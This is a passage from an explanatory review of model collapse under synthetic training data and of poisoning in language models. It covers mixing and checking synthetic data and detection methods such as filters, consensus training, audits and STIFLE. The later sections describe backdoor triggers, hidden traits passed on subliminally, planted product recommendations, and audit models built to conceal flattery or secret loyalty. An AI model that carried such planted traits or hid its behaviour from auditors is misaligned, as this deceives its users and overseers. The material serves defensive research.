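| Rare cases vanish | Disputed |
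| The model produces things that have no place in the real data | Yes |

Schaeffer and colleagues say that collapse, in the sense of losing rare cases, did not occur, because average perplexity levelled off and later models produced text to which the first model assigned higher probability. Neither observation rules out such a loss. An average can hide it, and a shift towards more probable text would be expected if rare text were disappearing. The experiment suggests some loss but does not measure how much.

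Researchers have also drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph because they defined collapse differently. In one test, Alemohammad and colleagues trained the face generator on real images and a growing pool of synthetic ones. The distance between its images and real ones doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues counted any increase as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues defined collapse as unlimited growth, so they took the result as evidence that it had been avoided.

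A single experiment can meet two definitions of model collapse for unrelated reasons. With the corrected estimate, the bell curve's variance shrinks to zero, while its average distance from the original curve grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the distance grows because the mean drifts, not because the variance shrinks.

That average covers many possible runs, including the few where the variance grows enormously. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that this average is of little use to developers, who can afford to train only one series of models. It proposes asking instead what will almost certainly happen in a single run. For the bell curve, the average variance never changes, even though almost every run eventually loses nearly all its variance.

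### How closely the experiments match current training

The language experiment replaced either all of the human text or 90% of it in every round. Schaeffer and colleagues call full replacement highly unrealistic, because existing text stays online after a model is trained and developers keep what they have already collected. About 55% of the tokens in the K2-Horizon models' training corpus, for example, were not synthetic.

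Nobody selected the synthetic text in the experiment either. Developers usually remove obvious defects, and many would probably discard a page that listed one colour of jackrabbit after another, so the experiment may overstate the damage in practice. But selection can also reduce variety. In the tests by Alemohammad and colleagues, favouring typical images preserved quality but made variety disappear faster. Similarly, a filter that removes strange text may also remove good text on unusual subjects.

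Each model in the experiment also learned from a single predecessor that was no more capable than itself. Developers now often use a stronger teacher, or have a model rewrite human web pages, which brings in facts from outside the loop. The fully synthetic model in *It's All Training* did well on tests, but this does not contradict the *Nature* result, because no model there was repeatedly trained on its own output.

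Models also learn from one another on the web without their developers intending it. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) examines this exchange and notes that few researchers have studied the long-term effects of deliberately training models on one another's data.

The small size of OPT-125m is another difference, but it is unclear whether it made collapse milder or more severe. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites earlier work in which larger models and datasets made collapse worse. Fine-tuning may also have understated the problem, since the pretrained model already had knowledge that did not come from the synthetic text. Shumailov and colleagues decided against training larger models from scratch because of the energy it would take.

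DeepLearning.AI's *Synthetic Data Distorts Models* judged that collapse was not a near-term risk, noting that developers had already used synthetic data to build strong models such as Llama 3.1 and Claude 3. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise expect no catastrophic rise in average error if developers keep adding synthetic data to human data. They do expect models to lose some rare cases, but cannot say how many or how quickly.

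The experiments more closely match specialised fields where real data are scarce. Alemohammad and colleagues give the example of medical institutions that share synthetic images to protect patients' privacy. If each institution trains its generator on the others' images, several rounds could pass with few new real scans, and unusual conditions would disappear from the synthetic images first.

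## Keeping real data and checking synthetic data: two remedies for collapse

Model collapse was most severe in experiments that discarded the human data after the first round and kept everything the models wrote. Developers can instead add synthetic data to the data they already have, and they can keep only the synthetic examples that pass a check. In tests, mostly on small models, keeping the existing data limited the growth of average error, and training on checked examples sometimes produced a model better than the one that wrote them. Neither remedy reliably protects against deliberate poisoning, because a dataset that preserves rare cases can also preserve planted ones.

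### Adding to the real data instead of replacing it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained several series of small language models from scratch. The original data was TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. It counts as the real data here, although OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote it. Each model generated a synthetic dataset as large as the original. The next model trained on that dataset alone in some series, and on that dataset plus all the earlier data, including the original, in others.

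The table gives the loss on test stories. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better.

| Model | First model | Fourth model, data replaced | Fourth model, data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (9 million parameters) | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| GPT-2, stories generated at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 1.75 |
| Llama 2 (12 million) | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2 (126 million) | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

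By the tenth GPT-2 model, replacement had raised the loss to 2.91, which means that perplexity had tripled from about 6 to 18.

Accumulation also gives each model more data than the one before, which could explain the result. To test this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a series in which the synthetic dataset grew just as fast but still replaced all earlier data. The fourth GPT-2 model's loss rose to 2.18, so dataset size was not the main reason.

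Accumulation brought small improvements, but synthetic stories were less useful than the originals in a test with a fifth of the stories. Adding three synthetic datasets lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28, while going through the original stories three times lowered it to 1.99.

Accumulation also worked for a model that generates the shapes of drug molecules, but less well for a generator of celebrity faces. With replacement, the face generator ended up producing a single face. With accumulation, its error still rose slowly, and the faces still varied in major features such as gender but seemed to lose glasses and accessories. The generator could still reproduce glasses when given a real photograph, but rarely produced them without one. A remedy can therefore keep the average error low while rare details disappear from the next model's training data.

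### Why the error stops growing

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. Training estimates the weights from noisy examples. Each model in the series generates the answers in the next model's training examples, with fresh noise added.

Let e₁ be the error in the first model's weights, and let e₂ and e₃ be the errors that the noise in the next two datasets would cause on their own. If each new dataset replaces the previous one, the third model's error is e₁ + e₂ + e₃.

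With accumulation, half of the second model's data is real, and fitting that half alone would give weights with an error of e₁. The other half comes from the first model and alone would give an error of e₁ + e₂. Fitting both halves together gives the average, e₁ + e₂/2. The third model averages over three datasets, so its error is e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3. New noise adds less error each time because it affects a smaller share of the data.

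Test error depends on the square of these errors, and independent errors add up as squares. Relative to the first model, the test error after n generations is:

replaced: 1 + 1 + … + 1 = n

accumulated: 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² < π²/6 ≈ 1.64

| Generation | Data replaced | Replaced by ever larger synthetic datasets | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
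| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

In the middle column, the tenth dataset is ten times the size of the first, and the error still grows without limit, though slowly. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* finds that increasing dataset size faster can prevent collapse even without old data, and that the size must increase faster still when estimates are biased. In the regression example, increasing it with the square of the generation number would be enough, but the tenth model would then need 100 times as much data as the first.

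Accumulation limits the damage in this example, but the first model, trained only on real data, remains the best. Later models have up to 64% more error than the first. The example also cannot show the loss of rare cases, because the models only supply new answers to the same real inputs.

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the limit to a wider class of statistical models. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved that accumulation can prevent collapse even as real data's share of the total approaches zero. Their proof assumes, among other things, that a model's probabilities change smoothly with its parameters, which they think is roughly true of neural networks. They also constructed artificial models that break this assumption. In one case, the first model fits the real data extremely well, but the second can fail badly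 even though its training set still contains all the original data.

### The objection that any synthetic share does harm

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that mixing in real data does not solve the problem as long as a fixed share of the data is synthetic. They too analysed linear regression, but they asked what happens as the dataset grows. With many examples per parameter, the test error is approximately:

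σ²d/n + p²c²

Here σ² is the amount of noise, d the number of parameters, n the number of examples and p the share of the data that is synthetic. The value c² is the average squared difference between the synthetic data's answers and the true ones, so a lower c² means better synthetic data. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error can't fall below the second term.

The table shows how high the floor is when σ² and c² are both 1, and how much data it takes for the floor to equal the ordinary error.

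| Synthetic share | Floor under the error | Examples per parameter at which the two terms are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 4 |

Dohmatob and colleagues give 1% as an example of a harmful share, while *Context Collapse* (2026) cites their work with a figure of 0.1%. The formula has no minimum harmful share, but a floor of 0.0001 would hardly matter in practice unless the developer had an enormous amount of data.

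Giving synthetic examples less weight in training does not remove the floor either. As the dataset grows, the best weight for them approaches zero, which amounts to throwing them away.

Dohmatob and colleagues also tested the theory on neural networks. In networks that read handwritten digits, improvement slowed and then stopped as the synthetic share rose. The evidence from language models is weaker. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on children's stories improved more slowly when some of the stories were synthetic, and the researchers expected, but did not show, that it would eventually stop improving. When they trained on synthetic stories alone, larger models did better than smaller ones up to about 10 billion tokens and worse beyond about 30 billion.

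This is consistent with the result on accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error keeps growing over many generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether more data keeps reducing it. Error can stay at or below 1.64 times its original value and still not fall as more data is added.

Barzilai and Shamir also point out that the synthetic data in *Strong Model Collapse* comes from a separate, inaccurate source rather than from a series of models trained on accumulating data. The height of the floor depends on how inaccurate that source is. If a more accurate source reduced c² from 1 to 0.01, the floor at a 50% share would fall from 0.25 to 0.0025. The theory therefore justifies worrying about poor synthetic data much more than it justifies avoiding all synthetic data.

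### How much synthetic text works best in pretraining

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues ran the largest direct test of how the share of synthetic data in training affects language models. They trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, mixing unfiltered web text with text generated by Mistral-7B, an open model. They measured the models' loss on other collections of English text, including Wikipedia articles.

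| Synthetic text | Best share found |
|---|---|
| Web pages rewritten in a clear, encyclopedic style | About 30% at all scales tested |
| Web pages rewritten as questions and answers | About 50% at small scales, falling towards 30% at larger ones |
| New textbook-style chapters | Often below 5% at small scales, rising at larger ones |

With a third of the data rewritten, models reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than with web text alone, at least on the larger datasets. Training only on rewritten text did not produce this speedup. The 30% figure is approximate, because the detailed search covered 20% and 50% but nothing in between, though the main experiments included 33%. The exact share may not matter much, since mixtures with 33% and 67% rewritten text performed similarly, although the higher share worked slightly less well for larger models.

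Text rewritten by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was better training material than text rewritten by a 3-billion-parameter one. Text from a 70-billion-parameter version was no better than text from the 8-billion-parameter model, and in the encyclopedic style it was worse.

Kang and colleagues see their results as evidence against the claim that any synthetic data does harm. They project that every mixture they tried would eventually reach a lower loss than web text alone. This fairly challenges the practical warning but does not refute the theorem, because Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the real data comes from exactly the same source as the test data. Unfiltered web pages also differ from the test collections, and rewriting may have improved the pages more than it distorted them.

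The textbook-style data did worse, which Kang and colleagues describe as consistent with the theory of collapse. But the formula predicts that the harm becomes visible as the dataset grows, whereas a mixture with 33% textbook data did worse than web text on small datasets and better after about 20 billion tokens.

These experiments covered a single round of training and measured only average loss, so a model trained on the best-scoring mixture could still lose rare subjects. They also left out synthetic code and worked mathematics. The K2-Horizon corpus is about 45% synthetic, which is above the best shares for larger models in these tests, but much of its synthetic data is of kinds Kang and colleagues did not test.

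### How little real data is enough

In June 2026, the French news site Techno-Science reported in *Comment empêcher l'effondrement des IA ?* that a single human example in a vast amount of synthetic data was enough to prevent collapse. The report is based on *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), a *Physical Review Letters* study of simple statistical models, in which the developer has to add the outside example in every round of retraining.

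Without outside data, these models eventually get stuck producing only a few kinds of output. Jangjoo and colleagues proved that one real example per round can prevent this, however many synthetic examples there are. Regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values, can also prevent it in some models.

Preventing collapse in this sense does not make a model accurate. Suppose a model writes stories about doctors, half of whom should be women, and each new model learns the share of women from its predecessor's stories plus one real story. According to the formula in the study, the long-run share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. It no longer gets stuck at 0% or 100%, but a reader could learn almost nothing from it about real doctors. With 50 real stories in each round, the share would typically be within about 5 percentage points of the correct value.

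Rare cases need far more real data. If one real document in a thousand mentions a disease and the developer adds one real document per round, a new mention arrives on average once every thousand rounds. The disease would be missing from the model's output nearly all the time.

Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks, which have far more parameters than the theory assumes, may behave differently. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) sets the stricter goal of keeping the models within a fixed distance of a stable state, and finds that this requires the ratio of human to synthetic data to stay above a threshold. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) also finds that real data reduced drift during retraining.

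Another approach changes how the model learns from the mixture. Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, describes a method called Truncated Cross-Entropy, published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. Ordinary training rewards a model for every correct prediction, including predictions it already makes confidently. Truncated Cross-Entropy gives those confident predictions less weight, so that common patterns do not keep growing stronger and the model learns more from unusual text. The method delays collapse but does not prevent it. The synthetic share could be more than 2.3 times as high as with ordinary training before models showed signs of collapse.

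### Keeping only what passes a check

A model's output often contains good answers that the model cannot pick out itself. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024), a small model learned to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that describe a matrix. When it gave one answer per problem, the answer was accurate to within 1% for 20.2% of problems. When it gave 50, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of problems, but the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability was that accurate for only 19.2%. A checker that recognises the good answers could therefore build a much better training set than the model could alone.

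The checker does not have to be perfect. Feng and colleagues analysed questions with two possible answers and an unlimited supply of synthetic examples. Let φ be the share of correct answers that the checker keeps and ψ the share of wrong answers that it keeps. The student learns the right answers if the teacher's error rate is below:

breaking point = 1 ÷ (1 + ψ/φ)

At this point, the checker keeps as many wrong answers as correct ones. Suppose the teacher gets 600 of 1,000 answers wrong.

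| Checker | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Breaking point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps 90% of correct and 30% of wrong answers | 360 | 180 | 75% | Student learns the right answers |
| Keeps 90% of correct and 70% of wrong answers | 360 | 420 | 56% | Student learns the wrong answers |

In theory, the student's accuracy drops from 100% to 0% at the breaking point, because with unlimited data the majority always determines what the student learns. In simulations with limited data, accuracy fell gradually. With one weak checker, students did best with about 10,000 selected examples and got worse with more, so collecting extra data cannot make up for poor checking.

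The eigenvalue model gave similar results. The student did worse than the teacher when trained on 10 million unchecked synthetic examples, 50 times as many as the teacher had learned from. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. A checker that kept every correct answer and rejected about half of the wrong ones was roughly enough for the student to match the teacher.

That is better than the formula predicts. A teacher with a 20% success rate is wrong 80% of the time, so the checker should have needed a breaking point above that, but about 65% was enough. Feng and colleagues describe the observed value as close to the error rate. The gap likely exists because wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, whereas a question with two possible answers has only one wrong answer.

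The formula also relies on averages. A checker that rejects most mistakes overall may still accept every mistake on one subject, and the student would learn those mistakes.

### Code, mathematics and open-ended writing

Code and mathematics are easier to check than most writing. A developer can run code against tests or compare a solution with a known answer. These checks take time and computing power, and the K2 Team, for example, did not use them.

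Passing such a check does not guarantee sound work. A program can pass its tests and still fail on an untested case, and a solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

There is no single correct essay or summary, so the checker has to use some measure of quality. Feng and colleagues tested this with news articles. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of 307,000 articles with human-written summaries, had it summarise all the articles, and tried three ways of selecting from the summaries it produced.

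The best method kept the summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. A student model trained on the top eighth did better than a model trained on all the human summaries. The output therefore contained a lot of useful material, but this method is not a practical way to save human effort because it requires a human summary of every article.

The other methods did not use human summaries. When Llama 2 kept the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability, the student did better than the teacher. When Llama 3, which wrote better summaries, selected them the same way, the student did about as well as with random selection. A model that writes better summaries is therefore not always better at selecting them. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 picked examples that were easy to learn, and that Llama 3's judgements were less closely related to Llama 2's output.

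Llama 2 also received new information, because it summarised real articles it had not been trained on. The result does not show that a model can improve indefinitely by selecting from its own writing. Keeping the most probable text may also reduce variety, as favouring typical images did in experiments by Alemohammad and colleagues. The test counted words shared with human summaries, which would not reveal such a loss.

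Developers can combine both remedies. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method that generates a large pool of questions, selects those that target the current model's weaknesses, and gets answers from a strong model or another reliable source. The developer adds the checked answers to all the earlier data. Each round then fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model, so errors in the previous model's parameters do not carry over directly.

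These remedies are harder to apply to text from the open web. *SynthSentry* (2026) observes that existing methods assume the developer controls the training loop, knows which model generated the data, or has correct answers to compare it with. A developer who downloads billions of web pages often has none of these advantages.

### Whether the remedies stop poison

Keeping real data protects against collapse because rare material stays in the training set, but poison is usually rare too. If an attacker has planted 250 documents in the original corpus, a developer who accumulates data will train every later model on all 250. Replacing the corpus with synthetic text would probably remove most of them, since teacher models seldom reproduced ordinary poison in the experiments by Liang and colleagues, but it would also remove much that the developer wants to keep.

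Adding clean data lowers the poisoning rate but may not weaken the attack if the number of poisoned documents matters more, as Souly and colleagues found. Accumulation makes the problem worse when poison spreads through ordinary answers, because each generation can add new copies to the old ones.

According to the theory of Jangjoo and colleagues, when a loop includes very little outside data, those few examples determine where the model ends up on average, whether or not they are true. If an attacker supplied the one "real" story about doctors in each round, the share of women would eventually drift towards whatever the attacker chose. This would take a very large number of rounds with a large synthetic dataset, but it is a reason to protect a small reserve of trusted data especially carefully.

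Checking works well against poison that makes an answer wrong. A test against known answers would reject gibberish, a planted refusal or a solution that gets the wrong result because it takes *e* to be 3.14. But it would accept a correct solution that also recommends a product, and ordinary software tests may miss a planted security hole.

Checking synthetic answers for correctness can raise the poisoning rate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers contain a planted recommendation but are otherwise correct, and 396 of the other 990 are correct. A perfect correctness checker keeps 406 answers, including all 10 poisoned ones, so the poisoning rate rises from 1% to about 2.5%, although the number of poisoned answers stays the same.

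Hidden traits are even harder to stop by checking the data. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues, the mathematical solutions that made student models misaligned were all correct, so a more accurate checker would not have helped.

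## Finding poison in synthetic datasets and trained models

Checking answers for correctness misses poison that leaves the answers correct. Developers can also look for the poison itself in the teacher model before it generates data, in the finished dataset, and in the trained student model. Most of these methods work well on the kind of poison they were designed to find, but much less well on other kinds.

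### Testing and choosing the teacher

The simplest test is to have the teacher answer a sample of the prompts the developer plans to use, then read the answers. If a share r of the answers contains poison, the chance of seeing it at least once in n answers is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Liang and colleagues measured an infection rate of about 0.2% for an ordinary slanted opinion. At that rate, a reader would have to check roughly 1,500 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned answer. The reader also has to recognise the poison, and a backdoor will not appear unless a prompt happens to contain the trigger. If the teacher model's parameters are public, the developer can also scan the teacher for backdoors, but this is impossible with a commercial model that runs only on its owner's servers.

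Blank and colleagues found that the traces a trait leaves in a model's text are largely specific to that model, so choosing a teacher from a different model family than the student gives some protection against subliminal learning.

A model's parameters can show which family it belongs to, even when its name does not. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) compared statistical patterns in the parameters of 128 models that other developers had derived from eight base models. The method assigned 98.44% of them to the right family. To identify the model that wrote a dataset, the method needs that model's parameters, so it cannot help a developer who has downloaded a dataset with no record of which model wrote it.

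Choosing a student model from a different family than the teacher does not protect against poison that is visible in the text, since any student can learn a product recommendation from training data that contains it. Some hidden biases also transfer between families, as one of the stereotypes did in experiments by Cho and colleagues.

### Filters, and what they leave behind

A keyword filter removes examples that contain suspicious words, or words that appear much more often than in a trusted dataset. A model-based filter asks a language model to judge each example. Both work well on crude poison. *Phantom Transfer* tested them on a published backdoor dataset whose poisoned examples contained the odd word "BadMagick". Both filters caught every poisoned example. The keyword filter wrongly flagged none of the other examples, and the model-based filter wrongly flagged 6% of them.

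Neither filter needed advance information about the attack. That information did matter for a subtler dataset about Israeli dishes, where the word filter caught none of the poison and a judge given a description of the attack caught all of it. The same study reported in February 2026 that none of eleven data-level defences reliably removed another kind of poison.

A filter that catches only some of the poison can leave a dataset almost as dangerous as before. Suppose 2% of a million synthetic examples are poisoned. A filter that catches 33% of the poison and wrongly flags 13.6% of the clean examples would miss 13,400 poisoned examples and flag about 133,000 clean ones. The perplexity detector performed about this well on smoother insertions.

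| | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Removed | 6,600 | about 133,000 |
| Left | 13,400 | about 847,000 |

About 95% of the examples the filter removes are clean. The poisoned share of the dataset falls only from 2% to about 1.6%. The 13,400 poisoned examples that remain are far more than the few hundred that planted a behaviour in experiments by Souly and colleagues.

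Losing clean examples may not matter much, because the teacher model can generate more. The remaining poison is the bigger problem, and running the same filter again would remove little of it. Even if each pass used a different filter with the same error rates and independent errors, it would take eleven filters to get below 250 poisoned examples, and together they would discard 80% of the clean data.

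### Outlier methods

Outlier methods look for examples that a model processes differently from the rest, so the developer doesn't need to know what the poison looks like. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), a study of medical images, defines the two best-known methods. Both start with a model's activations for all the examples that share a label.

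The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which these activations vary most and scores each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction. Suppose that 95 clean examples have a value of 0 in this direction and five poisoned ones have a value of 10. The average is 0.5, so each clean example scores 0.25 and each poisoned one scores about 90. This works if poison is the main source of variation. If the examples differ more in length or subject, the highest scores will go to unusually long texts or rare subjects instead.

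Activation clustering reduces each example's activations to ten numbers, divides the examples into two groups by similarity, and treats the smaller group as possible poison. But the usual algorithm, k-means, always produces two groups, even when there is no poison, so the study flags the smaller group only if it contains at most 35% of the examples. This limit reduces false alarms on clean data but doesn't eliminate them.

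Both methods were designed for classifiers, and a set of written answers has no class labels. They also depend on the poison having some distinctive feature. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested spectral signatures on programming data poisoned without an explicit trigger. The best F1 score, which combines the share of poison caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.34, reached when 20% of the data was poisoned. A detector that caught 34% of the poison and was right about 34% of its flags would get the same score.

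For detecting subliminal traits, the changes that training on a dataset would make to a model may be more informative than the model's activations on that data. Hadley and Gultepe calculated the average change that training on a set of number lists would cause in the original model. This change correlated with the teacher's steering vector, while the model's activations on the same lists did not. They found this only for teachers biased with a steering vector, and a developer would have a vector to compare with only if they already suspected a particular trait. The test for prejudices by Cho and colleagues also requires the developer to suspect a prejudice first.

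### Paraphrasing

A developer can also have another model reword the whole dataset. This removes most triggers made of odd strings and can remove subliminal signals. According to Hadley and Gultepe, earlier experiments destroyed the signal in number lists by shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the responses.

But rewording leaves most slanted claims in place, and a biased rewriter can add its own preference, as happened in the experiments by Gisler and colleagues. The rewriter should therefore not be the suspect teacher or a model closely related to the student.

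### Agreement between several teachers

If one supplier's data contains poison, other suppliers' data for the same task probably does not contain the same poison. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train a model on what the suppliers' data has in common. The developer has to know which supplier each example came from, but not which suppliers to trust.

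The developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the same base model on each supplier's data. These copies, the teachers, generate new answers to all the suppliers' prompts by combining their probabilities at every token. The developer then fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on the new answers.

Narang and colleagues tested two rules for combining the teachers' probabilities. The minimum rule gives each token the lowest probability that any teacher gives it. The base-relative rule compares each teacher's probability for a token with the base model's. If every teacher changed the probability in the same direction, the rule applies the smallest of those changes. Otherwise, it uses the base model's probability. Both rules then rescale the results to add up to 1.

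Suppose one of two suppliers has planted recommendations for Velmora, the invented vitamin pill. The table shows made-up probabilities for the next word in a sentence about what to try for tiredness.

| Next word | Base model | Poisoned teacher | Clean teacher | Average of teachers | Minimum rule | Base-relative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sleep | 40% | 50% | 70% | 60% | 83% | 63% |
| coffee | 59% | 9% | 29% | 19% | 15% | 36% |
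| Velmora | 1% | 41% | 1% | 21% | 2% | 1% |

Averaging halves the poisoned teacher's influence, while both consensus rules remove nearly all of it. Narang and colleagues proved that another common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from any of the teachers, produces only a kind of average when used alone.

They tested the method in three settings. In the first two, both teachers learned to end answers with a joke, which stood in for a useful skill. Each teacher also learned an unwanted trait. In the first setting, it began answers with its own odd prefix. In the second, it picked up a preference for pandas or eagles from number lists. In the third setting, four teachers learned to classify users' requests, and one, two or three of them also trained on bad medical advice.

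| Unwanted behaviour | Useful skill in the student | Unwanted behaviour in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Visible prefix | 94.1% of answers ended with a joke | None in 320 answers |
| Hidden animal preference | 86.2% of answers ended with a joke | 0.55 percentage points above the base model |
| Bad medical advice | 86.4–87.5% of requests classified correctly | 2.5–5.0% of medical answers |

The students learned the skill about as well as the teachers did. The base model classified 65.8% of requests correctly, while the four teachers classified 85.3% to 87.2% correctly. Training one model on all the data or averaging the teachers' parameters also preserved the skill, but the resulting models showed more of the unwanted behaviour.

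*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposed an earlier method that compares the models' whole answers and gives none if they agree too little. When Narang and colleagues tried this method, it refused every request in the prefix test. Comparing single tokens instead lets the teachers drop a disputed token and continue.

Requiring all teachers to agree lets a single supplier block something useful. When one of four suppliers' datasets contained no jokes, the minimum rule produced none in 128 answers. Requiring only three teachers to agree brought back 104. But this looser rule also let through 36 bad medical answers out of 80 when three of the four teachers had learned them. It let through 13 when only two had, so requiring three to agree does not fully block what two teachers share.

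Differences in wording cause a similar problem. When one teacher wrote "Joke:" and the other "Humor:", the minimum rule produced only five jokes in 128 answers. Treating similar phrases as agreement raised the number to 111.

The method's main weakness is that agreed answers can still be wrong. One attacker could pose as several suppliers, or several suppliers could unknowingly generate their data with the same poisoned model, which is a realistic risk with synthetic data. The tests did not use independently collected datasets. In the medical test, for instance, teachers with the same role trained on the same data and differed only in random settings. Narang and colleagues have also not tested the method against attackers who know the rule and adapt to it.

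### Behavioural audits

After training, developers can audit a model by questioning it and looking for unexpected behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to test such audits. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secret loyalty to a country, and does not reveal it when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with various tools, the most effective of which used other models to generate varied prompts for the model being audited. The behaviours were easier to find if a model had learned them from synthetic documents than from demonstrations, and harder to find if it had been better trained not to reveal them.

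Direct questions can still help when a model has no such training. In *Phantom Transfer*, a judge model flagged as suspicious all its evaluations of models with a planted opinion, but also 30% of those of the clean control. It did much worse when the opinion appeared only after a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing tool, gave poisoned and clean models similar scores.

Auditors should also ask about related traits. Zhao and Zhong found that subliminal learning often strengthens related preferences, whether the training data is numbers, chemical symbols, code or solutions to maths problems. The groups of traits that rose together were fairly similar across five models, with typical correlations of 0.72 for cities, 0.59 for colours and 0.46 for animals. An audit for a suspected preference for one city should therefore include other cities in its region.

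Harmless examples from many tasks in the training data can hide poison from an audit. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a method that shortlists three of 141 tasks as possible targets of poisoning, then examines them. The method passed 4 of 12 poisoned models as clean when the training data included harmless examples from 20 tasks, 8 when it included 40 tasks, and 11 when it included 100. As the number of tasks grew, harmless ones increasingly displaced the poisoned one from the shortlist.

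### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

A developer who has a model from before and after fine-tuning can compare the two versions directly. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) does this by running 10,000 random web texts through both versions, subtracting the old activations from the new ones at each of the first five tokens, and averaging the results. The differences reveal what the model was fine-tuned on, even though the web texts are unrelated to it.

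There are two main ways to interpret such a difference. One is to translate it into the words it most resembles. For a Qwen model that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers, these included "cat" and "kitty". The other is to add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it generates text, which exaggerates whatever it learned in fine-tuning. This made the same model include cats in a joke about a barista and a physicist.

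The researchers gave this information to an AI agent and had it work out what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. With five questions, the agent identified at least the general subject for 91% of the models. An agent without the information did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Details were harder to identify, and the agent with the information got a high grade for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without it.

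The method works much less well on mixed training data. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces considerably. When the amounts were equal, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the subject of the fine-tuning documents. Broad training of a chatbot left few or no traces. Most real training sets are mixed, so the 91% probably overstates how well the method would find poison in them. Only one of the 33 models was a case of subliminal learning.

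### Discovering a hidden trait without knowing what it is

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces STIFLE, a method that looks for subliminal traits nobody has suspected. Most earlier ways of blocking these traits, such as removing a known steering vector, require the developer to know what the trait is.

STIFLE is based on the idea that a teacher's hidden trait affects everything it writes in much the same way, while the skills a student learns vary from task to task. The developer has the suspect teacher write several datasets for very different tasks, then fine-tunes a separate copy of the same base model on each. Subtracting the base model's parameters from each copy's gives one list of changes per dataset. STIFLE then looks for the direction that all these changes share.

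It measures the inconsistency of any direction as:

inconsistency = variance across datasets ÷ (average change)²

The average change alone would mislead, because skills usually change the parameters more than the trait does. STIFLE therefore divides the average by the variance, as in this invented example with one trait and one skill.

| | Change with dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Average | Variance | Average ÷ variance |
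|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.02 | 50 |
| Skill | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2.67 | 1.5 |

In the plain average, the skill is four times as large as the trait. After the division, the trait is 33 times as large as the skill. In practice the developer doesn't know which direction is which, so STIFLE carries out the division for all directions at once:

estimated trait direction ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

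Here Δ̄ is the average change and S is a matrix that records how the changes vary together across the datasets. The calculation takes little compute even for a model with billions of parameters, because it reduces to a problem with only as many dimensions as there are datasets.

Egan and colleagues proved that the estimate is close to the real trait under three assumptions. The trait has to appear in every dataset, and much more consistently than any skill. Its strength must not rise and fall with any skill, which could happen if a task required the trait. And the datasets must be varied enough for changes specific to one task to cancel out. Apart from small errors, the share of the estimate (measured by its squared length) that points away from the trait is then at most:

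(inconsistency of the trait ÷ inconsistency of the most consistent skill)²

In the example, this is about 1.4%.

The researchers tested STIFLE with Qwen2.5-7B and teacher models that preferred a certain animal. The teachers wrote 10,000 examples for each of ten tasks: lists of numbers, colours, names, chemical elements, musical instruments and minerals, as well as code, mathematical reasoning, common-sense reasoning and news summaries. Filters removed references to the animal. The preference still passed to the student through all ten tasks, but unevenly. News summaries from a teacher that preferred whales made the student choose whales nearly every time, while those from a teacher that preferred giraffes had no effect.

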